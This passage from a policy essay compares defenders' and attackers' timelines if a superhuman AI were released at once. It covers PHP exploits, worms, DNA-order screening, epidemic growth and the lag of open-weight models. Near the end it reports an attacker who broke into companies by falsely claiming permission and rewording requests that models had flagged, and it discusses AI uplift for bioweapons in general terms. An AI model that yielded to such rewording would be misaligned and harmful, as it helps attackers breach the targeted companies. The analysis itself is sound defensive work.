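The attackers' main difficulty was that no single exploit worked everywhere, because each had to match the target's PHP version, extensions and application. Computers also shuffle where programs sit in memory, which makes this kind of attack unreliable. One security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) added that many of the public exploits were "vibe coded", meaning that people had let an AI write them with little checking, and that most did not work on real systems.

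A stronger AI would remove much of this protection. Hacktron timed models as they adapted a PHP exploit to a new target. The best closed models did it in hours, and the open models it tested failed. So in October, the models that could do this work were closed, and their providers could still refuse to help attackers. If everyone had received the strongest model at once, many more attackers could have tailored exploits to their targets during the same patch gap.

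### Noticing an attack

According to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*, Amazon's analysts found the attempt of 17 October on 21 October, while reviewing old records. It had reached a honeypot, a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers, and Amazon could not tell whether it would have worked on a real server. On 23 October, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a rule for detecting attempts. It added the flaws to its list of exploited flaws on 26 October and gave federal agencies until 29 October to act.

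Attackers can move much faster than this. In the firewall attacks, they went from the first connection to lasting control of the device in under 15 minutes, as Dream reported in TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026).

AI can also speed up detection. Dream used an AI system to reconstruct the operation from the attackers' logs and about 40 scripts they left behind. A hospital with a superhuman AI could have it read every log as it was written. But an AI can stop a 15-minute attack only if somebody has already authorised it to disconnect machines without asking. Hospitals have good reason to hesitate, because a false alarm could cut doctors off from patient records. The withdrawn reports in October show that even security companies mistake failed attacks for successful ones.

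### Writing the repair

An AI might write a candidate repair in minutes. For PHP, the harder problem was agreeing on one. Some proposals would have stopped existing programs from working, others might have let attackers crash servers, and some required changes to extensions that other people maintained. The security team wanted consensus among the developers and could not reach it, so the work stalled. The repair became the top priority after Calif's report in August, but it took until October. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, called the delay a structural failure and is changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

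The PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Between July and the disclosure, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and handled more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI makes such reports easy to produce. It could also help sort them, but the team would have to trust it to discard the right ones.

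Volunteers did much of the patching. The Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, for example, helped provide updates for old versions of PHP. The PHP project issued official repaired releases only for version 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, it published source code with a minimal fix, which somebody still had to turn into a working update.

The developers also had to coordinate the release. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret under an embargo until a repair is ready, and give some suppliers early access so that their customers can update as soon as it is released. The PHP embargo failed in several ways. The flaws' reference numbers began to circulate on 20 October, so the developers brought the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it was deleted. The next morning, Chainguard released its repaired version ahead of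 time, which let attackers study the repair before most users could install one.

Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends embargoes and blames companies that use early access to get attention. If everyone had a superhuman AI, embargoes would come under strain even if nobody broke the rules. Suppliers need time to test a repair, but each extra day gives attackers another chance to find the flaw themselves. After a leak, attackers may need only an hour or two to turn a hint into an exploit.

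### Getting the repair installed

When one organisation controls the software, it can install a repair quickly. On 17 October a researcher reported that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, were weak enough that criminals might be able to impersonate those sites. Google blocked the keys in Chrome within two hours. GitLab repaired its hosted service before it announced the later flaw in the table, so customers using that service had no patch gap.

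Customers who ran GitLab on their own machines had to install the repair themselves. Alpine Linux, a project that maintains a version of the Linux operating system, first upgraded to the wrong release. It installed the right one after attackers had targeted the project, but was still exposed because GitLab applied part of the repair only in its official packages. The project found no sign that the attackers had got in but couldn't rule it out, so it rebuilt the system and reset every password.

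The scanning company Censys found that nearly a week after the PHP repair, about 11.2 million of the servers that report their version were running a repaired one and 32.5 million were not (Cybernews, *PHP exploitation in full force*, 2026). Updates surged for two days and then fell sharply. The number of vulnerable installations had hardly fallen since 23 October, when Censys counted 34.4 million (Root.cz, *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*). Another 60 million servers do not report a version.

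Wiz's figures are more encouraging. It found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by 67% in the first week, though nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Censys scans the whole internet, including unmaintained sites, while Wiz presumably sees mostly organisations that pay for security. Censys also counts some repaired servers as vulnerable, because Linux suppliers often add a fix without changing the version number.

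Many owners had no easy update to install. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the developers no longer supported. Other owners did not know they were using PHP. PHP was part of the firewalls that Dream's attackers broke into, and a firewall's owner has to wait for the manufacturer's update. On 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

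An AI could find forgotten copies of PHP on a hospital's network, much as Murphy and Stone thought one could have found the application Equifax overlooked. It could also test each update before installing it. If the manufacturer had not written an update, the AI would have to repair the product itself, which might void a warranty or a safety certificate.

Organisations that could not update in time could take their systems offline, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services shut websites down as a precaution. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its own advice. Disconnecting stops the attack but also stops the service, and it works only when there is some warning.

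### The worst case

The fastest attacks on record came from worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without human help. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet, about 75,000 of them, in roughly ten minutes. Six months earlier, Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw that Slammer exploited.

Repairs spread far more slowly than attacks. Xiao and colleagues use the timetable of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers automatically. The service takes about seven days to offer a repair to 90% of them, which is about 1,000 times as long as the Slammer worm took to spread. It forces a restart only on day 11.

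Once such a worm is loose, nobody can install repairs fast enough to matter. The damage depends on how many machines already have the repair when it starts. Suppose that 5% of machines never receive repairs and that, among the rest, the number still unrepaired falls by 90% each week. The share of machines that a worm could infect then depends on how soon after the repair an attacker has it ready:

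| Time from repair to worm | Machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% |
| 1 day | 73% |
| 1 week | 15% |
| 59 days (as with WannaCry) | 5% |

The AI models of 2026 have moved attackers from the bottom of this table towards the top. Defenders gain little from repairing software faster unless the repairs reach most machines within hours. The table covers only the case where attackers learn of the flaw from the repair. If they find it before the repair is released, every machine is vulnerable.

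Few flaws are suitable for a worm like Slammer, which needed a single message that worked on every target. An exploit that fails nine times in ten, or that takes hours to adapt to each server, spreads far more slowly and gives defenders time to react. A superhuman AI could prepare versions in advance for the most common systems. This would be easiest for devices that all run identical software, such as one manufacturer's firewalls. The AI is too large for the worm to carry to most machines, but the worm could send queries to a copy running elsewhere. Defenders could try to block that connection.

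### Software with fewer flaws

Even with faster repair, defenders still have to react to each new flaw. Xiao and colleagues recommend reducing the number of flaws instead, for example by moving critical programs to languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors. Both PHP flaws were errors of this kind.

Mozilla has some evidence that such changes hold up against AI. In recent years, researchers had repeatedly found ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects, instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that AI models tried and failed to get around the browser's layered defences, including this one. The change did not rule out other kinds of attack, and GLM-5.3 later escaped the sandbox through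 a different flaw.

In formal verification, a programmer states mathematically what a program must and must not do, then proves that it complies. A test shows only that a program worked on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every possible input. Few companies have used the method because it required rare expertise and became unmanageable for large programs, but AI may change that. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it had used formal verification to check over 100 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs share) and had found flaws that trillions of test runs had missed.

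Sundararajan, who works on formal verification, explains that proving a program correct does not guarantee that it is secure. Somebody has to decide what the program should do and state it correctly. A hospital could prove that its records system never reads memory it shouldn't, but the system could still show one patient's file to another if nobody had written a rule against it. The proof also depends on a simplified description of the program and the machine it runs on, and an attacker can exploit whatever the description leaves out. A superhuman AI could write both the rules and the proofs, but people would then have to check that the rules match what they intended.

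These methods favour defenders because an attacker gains nothing from searching for a flaw that does not exist, however good his AI is, but applying them to software already in use takes time. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get a lot worse before they got better, and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. He gave no basis for the figure, and Sundararajan points out that AI companies could profit from selling protection. Even if Clinton is right, the new software will protect only those who install it, and many of the servers still exposed in October were running versions of PHP last officially updated four years earlier.

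## Biological attacks and biological defence

A software company can send a patch to a billion machines overnight at almost no cost per copy, but protecting people against a disease requires designing a vaccine, testing it on volunteers, manufacturing billions of doses and delivering them. Each person's body then needs time to build up protection. Even if a superhuman AI designed the vaccine in an afternoon, people would remain exposed for months.

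Attackers also have physical work to do. An extortionist with a working exploit can take over a hospital's firewall in minutes, whereas someone who wants to start an epidemic needs materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a lot of time, and a problem with any of these can make the attempt fail. Defenders therefore have more chances to prevent a biological attack than a software attack. But if a contagious disease gets loose, infected people spread it without any further effort by the attacker.

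### What an AI could do for an attacker

A superhuman AI would help an attacker most with knowledge and planning. It could explain the research, point out an unworkable plan and suggest why an experiment failed. Until now, an untrained attacker has needed an expert accomplice for this.

Hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge, is harder to pass on in words, and people acquire it mostly through practice. An AI watching through a camera could correct some mistakes as they happened, but the user would still have to do the work. This obstacle would shrink if robots or commercial laboratories did the work instead, and those laboratories would have to check their customers as carefully as sellers of dangerous materials do.

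An AI can't supply materials, make cells grow much faster, or remove the need for tests. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes an experiment in which AI composed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, but the researchers could confirm this only by making them. An attacker also can't find out how a new disease will spread among people without infecting people. He then has to deliver the weapon without getting caught, which is a much bigger obstacle for weapons that harm only those directly exposed than for contagious ones.

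Suppose an attacker must overcome four obstacles, with an independent 10% chance at each. He succeeds one time in 10,000. If an AI raises his chance to 90% at two of them, he succeeds about one time in 120. With ten attempts a year, the annual risk of a successful attack rises from 0.1% to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI could make attacks far more likely to succeed even if it helped with only half of the obstacles. The other half would still provide a lot of protection, since nearly every attempt would succeed if the AI removed all four.

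### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and a laboratory, but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

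Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI dividing the success rate by about four or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison.

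Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. More of the people with AI completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI users' opinion of their assistants fell over the weeks.

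A small advantage at each task can compound. If a novice has a 40% chance at each of three tasks, he completes all three 6.4% of the time. If each chance is 1.4 times as high, he completes all three 17.6% of the time, 2.7 times as often. The trial did not find an improvement of that size, but it was too small to rule one out.

The trial by Hong and colleagues also tested models that are now out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a paper for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the AI users as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested a lack of manual skill. According to the notebooks, only 29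 had followed a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the manual work may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

Bad advice caused much of the trouble. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. This makes the trial less reassuring than it first appeared. But the 29 may also have been the more careful participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests.

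AI already helps novices a lot on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology questions, planning exercises and programming problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to an article for the AI-testing organisation METR (2026) by a co-author of the laboratory trial. Novices in that trial could use models about as good as o3 and still mostly failed.

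No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared. There also seems to be no such trial with experienced biologists, who may become dangerous earlier than novices because they could judge an AI's advice and carry it out.

### What the developers have concluded

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can help people make existing weapons, and CB-2 covers models that can help them make new ones. According to the outside reviewers at MCNAIR, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the extremely specialised experts needed to design and deploy a new weapon.

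Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June 2026 but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited, though uncertain, help to people who lack the ability to make such weapons.

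*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, explains the earlier finding on Mythos Preview. The model tended to favor complicated plans over practical ones and couldn't reliably identify which would work. In a trial where people used it to plan a catastrophic scenario, expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and credible in practice.

Anthropic is judging its own products, and at least the wording of the threshold it uses has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now refers to whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. MCNAIR also points out that the finding on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on tests with human participants, which are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

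A superhuman AI would cross the CB-2 threshold almost by definition, because it outperforms the specialists the threshold refers to. The 2026 findings therefore describe the starting point for a release, not the danger that would follow it.

Hosted models also refuse many biology questions, sometimes harmless ones. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports a test using one question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. An expert gave Opus 5's answer 75% and the answers of two open-weight models 85%. One question proves little about overall ability, but it shows how easily anyone can go elsewhere for an answer. After an open-weight release, the remaining checks would have to be in the physical world.

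### Checking who orders DNA

Laboratories often buy custom DNA by mail. The companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. This screening works whichever AI the customer has used, and it happens before anyone is in danger. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

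Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, who heads one of them, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that partly solves this problem. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that a government institute has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must refuse jobs that such software has not approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more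 for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts whether the institute will get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, said screening was necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

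American law also covers only part of the world market. About 34% of DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of the two countries' talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects the gap to narrow without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar rules.

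*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened, 90% of those caught a dangerous order, and attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would stop 72% of dangerous orders. That would cut the risk substantially, and each refusal could also lead to a police visit. But 28% of dangerous orders would still get through, so screening can't be the only defence against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

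AI may also weaken the screening itself. Most systems check whether a sequence resembles a known threat, and Gammack warns that they become less reliable when AI can design sequences unlike anything in nature. A superhuman AI could help suppliers predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, but they would have to install the improved screening software before anyone ordered a dangerous new sequence.

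### From 100 cases to a vaccine

If screening fails, the outcome depends on how quickly the disease spreads and how quickly people respond. Suppose that 100 people are infected and that the number of cases doubles every T days. After t days, the number of cases is

N = 100 × 2^(t/T)

The results are very sensitive to T:

| Doubling time | Cases after 30 days | Cases after 60 days | Cases after 100 days |
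|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 440 | 1,950 | 14,100 |
| 7 days | 1,950 | 38,000 | 2 million |
| 5 days | 6,400 | 410,000 | 105 million |
| 3 days | 102,400 | 105 million | More than the world's population |

With a doubling time of three days, the number of infections given by the formula passes the world's population on day 79. Real epidemics slow down before that point because people become immune or stay at home, leaving fewer people to infect. The calculation shows how much time defenders have before most of the damage is done.

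In 2021, the G7 governments adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain approved a vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. A year after that, only a little over half of the world's people had received a dose.

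AI could hardly have saved much time on a vaccine design that took two days. Testing and manufacture took most of the remaining time. A superhuman AI might plan better trials, predict side effects and find spare factories, but volunteers' immune systems would still need weeks to respond, and regulators would want to see whether vaccinated people stayed healthy. The 100 Days Mission aims to do some of this work in advance, for example by developing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic. That preparation would help less against a pathogen unlike any in those families.

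Suppose AI nevertheless halved the target to 50 days. If infections doubled every seven days, about 14,000 people would have been infected by the time the vaccine was ready, instead of 2 million. If they doubled every three days, 10 million would have been infected, and the number would keep doubling while factories made the doses. Faster vaccines could therefore contain a slow outbreak but would come too late for a very fast one.

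### Defences that must already be there

Work on a vaccine starts when somebody notices the outbreak. If noticing it takes three weeks longer, a disease that doubles every seven days will have infected eight times as many people by then, and one that doubles every three days will have infected 128 times as many. Doctors usually notice a new disease when enough patients have unusual symptoms, so a disease with mild early symptoms could spread widely before they notice it.

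In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed monitoring sewage and travellers for any genetic material that is rapidly becoming more common, whether or not it matches a known pathogen. This could help detect new pathogens designed by AI. An AI could sort through the data, but cities and airports would need to have collected samples for long enough to know what was normal. A start-up, Radical Numerics, says its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently.

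Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design a test for it quickly. Researchers in Berlin had one for Covid-19 within days, but the United States was short of tests for weeks, partly because the first official kits were faulty. A superhuman AI would design tests well, but making millions of them would still depend on having factories and chemicals ready.

Esvelt did not expect vaccines to arrive in time to stop a fast-spreading attack, so he emphasised barriers that work against any airborne disease. He wanted countries to stockpile high-quality respirators (tight-fitting masks) for at least the workers who provide food, water, power and law enforcement. These workers could then keep doing their jobs while others stayed at home. He also proposed reducing the live germs in indoor air with better ventilation and a type of ultraviolet lamp that may be safe to use around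 people.

Imperfect barriers can still slow or stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and each round of infection takes three days. If masks and cleaner air prevent 30% of infections, each person infects 1.4 others on average, and the doubling time rises from three days to about six. After 100 days there are some 7 million cases, whereas without barriers the formula passes the world's population weeks earlier. If the barriers prevent 60%, each person infects 0.8 others and the outbreak dies out.

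The result also depends on when the barriers go up. If they prevent 60% of infections from the first day, an outbreak that starts with 100 people ends after about 500 infections. If people start using the same masks and filters 30 days later, it ends after about 600,000. Nobody can make billions of respirators or refit most buildings in 30 days, so the masks would have to be stockpiled and the filters installed before an attack. Sampling programmes, screening of DNA orders, and factories that can switch to a new vaccine must also exist beforehand. A superhuman AI could help people use all of these better, but if attackers got it on the same day as defenders, the defenders would have only what they had already built.

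Some governments have begun to invest. *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on new medicines and vaccines as well as on preventing misuse. This research is useful, but it would not by itself create a stockpile of respirators.

### Mirror life

Vaccines, drugs and tests are designed for pathogens that resemble known life. The mirror bacteria that some scientists stopped trying to create would not resemble it, because their molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the natural enemies that keep other bacteria in check. If so, they could spread through soil and water as well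 as between hosts, and nobody knows how to remove them from the environment.

Nobody has made mirror bacteria. In 2024 the scientists thought that doing so would take at least a decade and large investments. They inferred the danger from how immune systems and ecosystems work. Mirror bacteria might grow too poorly outside a laboratory to do much harm, but this is hard to test safely. A superhuman AI might also considerably shorten the time needed to make them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe.

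If mirror bacteria spread, medicine might help some patients, but most people would depend on physical barriers such as filters, which can stop a particle whatever its molecules look like. People would need, for years or permanently, clean air and water, and probably farms protected from the soil outside.

Protecting everyone this way might be affordable if AI ran much of industry. If a respirator, spare filters and a share in cleaning the air of buildings cost $500 per person, protecting 8 billion people would cost $4 trillion, a little under 4% of annual world output. If automated factories cut the price to a tenth, the total would be $400 billion, which governments could find in an emergency. Sealed farms would cost far more, though the same factories could build them too.

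The argument gives some reason to think that civilisation could survive even a pathogen without a cure. It does not apply to wild plants and animals, which nobody can put behind filters. It also assumes the factories already exist. An AI released today could design them, but people would have to build the early ones with existing machines, which might take years. An attacker could begin with existing laboratories.

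## Whether defenders could keep pace without a head start

After a release, defenders have to improve their existing defences while attackers are using the same AI. A staged release lets defenders start earlier. How much the extra days help depends on how long the defence takes.

Let A be the number of days attackers need, once they have the AI, to produce a working attack. Let D be the number of days defenders need, once they have it, to get a defence in place. If defenders get the AI H days before attackers, the exposure window in days is

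W = D − A − H, or zero if that is negative

When everyone gets the AI at once, the head start H is zero, so the window is D − A. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical defenders. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for 14 days in August 2026. It published them about 140 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Defender | D | A | Window with no head start | With 14 days | With 140 days |
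|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker that updates its users automatically | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital that tests every update first | 120 | 1 | 119 | 105 | 0 |
| Owner of a medical device that has to be replaced | 400 | 1 | 399 | 385 | 259 |
| City that has to fit air filters before an epidemic | 1,095 | 180 | 915 | 901 | 775 |

A two-week head start eliminates the browser maker's period of exposure but shortens the hospital's by only 12%. With a 140-day head start, the hospital is safe, but the device's owner is still exposed for more than eight months. Even a long head start makes little difference to the city unless the city began fitting filters years earlier.

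Saving a day can also matter more against some threats than others. If an epidemic doubles every seven days, introducing a defence 14 days sooner means starting with a quarter as many cases. If extortion attempts come at a steady rate, introducing a defence 14 days sooner prevents about 14 days' worth of attacks.

Most hospitals would not get the AI early, but they could still benefit if their software makers did. Suppose a software maker with early access publishes a patch on day 30, and a hospital takes another 60 days to install it. If attackers get the AI on day 140, the hospital will have had the patch installed for 50 days. Attackers can study the patch before day 140, but only with older tools. If everyone gets the AI at once, attackers have it from the first day, and the hospital is exposed for almost all of the 90 days before it installs the patch.

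### The head starts of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The researchers work for Anthropic, and their figure counts every flaw found, whether or not a fix was installed.

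The PHP flaws show how a head start can run out between discovery and repair. Researchers whose tools included Mythos reported the decisive problem on 11 August, and the repair came out on 21 October. GLM-5.3's weights became public around 28 August. For about 54 days, anyone could have downloaded a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits and used it on code that still had the flaws. There is no evidence that an attacker did so.

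Z.ai's delay was much shorter. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would use the next two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Axios reported that it also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. By then, Z.ai's models had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 of them, about 2%, and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects.

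Volunteer maintainers can hardly fix a backlog like that in two weeks. Once the weights were released, an attacker could search the same 269 projects with the same model and probably find many of the same flaws. Customers could also use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's hosted service from launch day, so an attacker who got past its safeguards did not have to wait for the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting arrangement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits.

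Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Access to Mythos 5, a version of the same model without Fable's training to refuse offensive requests, remained limited. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

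The order helped defenders very little. Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter in which security specialists asked the government to reverse it. They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Mowshowitz writes in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos, and that the order did nothing to stop companies from training better models. On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, by September.

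Developers can also give early warning of a single discovery instead of early access to a model. In November 2026 Anthropic found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which cryptographers had thought safe even from quantum computers. It shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government before publishing, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack would need an impossibly large quantum computer. If it had been practical, defenders would have had to replace the encryption in a vast number of products, and D might have been several years. With a superhuman AI in everyone's hands, an attacker could make such a discovery on the first day and keep it secret.

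### How long the lag lasts

Even without a deliberate delay, defenders have had some head start because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this lag "preparation time". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Breaking through one of these networks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2.

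Two other groups used broader measures. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

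| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so defenders now seem to have less time to prepare. The lag also varies by skill. If Lee and Barry count back from GLM-5.3's release in August, they place it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Yet in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which puts the lag on that skill below five months.

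Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones in general ability by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months, and estimated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and other figures don't show the lag shrinking steadily. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

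Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks AI can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trailed closed ones by the same 5.7 months. Defenders with closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as those attackers could handle with open ones. Defenders would lose that advantage if a model were released to everyone at once.

But the measured lag overstates the head start for any ability already sold to the public through a closed model, because attackers can buy it too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions and claimed that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine,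 and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Defenders get a head start close to the full lag only when a developer withholds an ability from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argued in 2025 that governments can't hold back such abilities for long and should use the buffer to make society more resilient. The buffer exists because the first system with a new ability is usually expensive to build and run, and the cost then falls. Pilz and colleagues modelled this as the access effect. Publishing a superhuman model removes the part of the buffer that comes from the cost of training.

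Part of the buffer would remain, because large models are also expensive to run. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An extortionist without a data centre would have to use a weaker model or rent the strong one from a hosting company, and renting would be possible on the first day.

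### The dispute over an open Mythos

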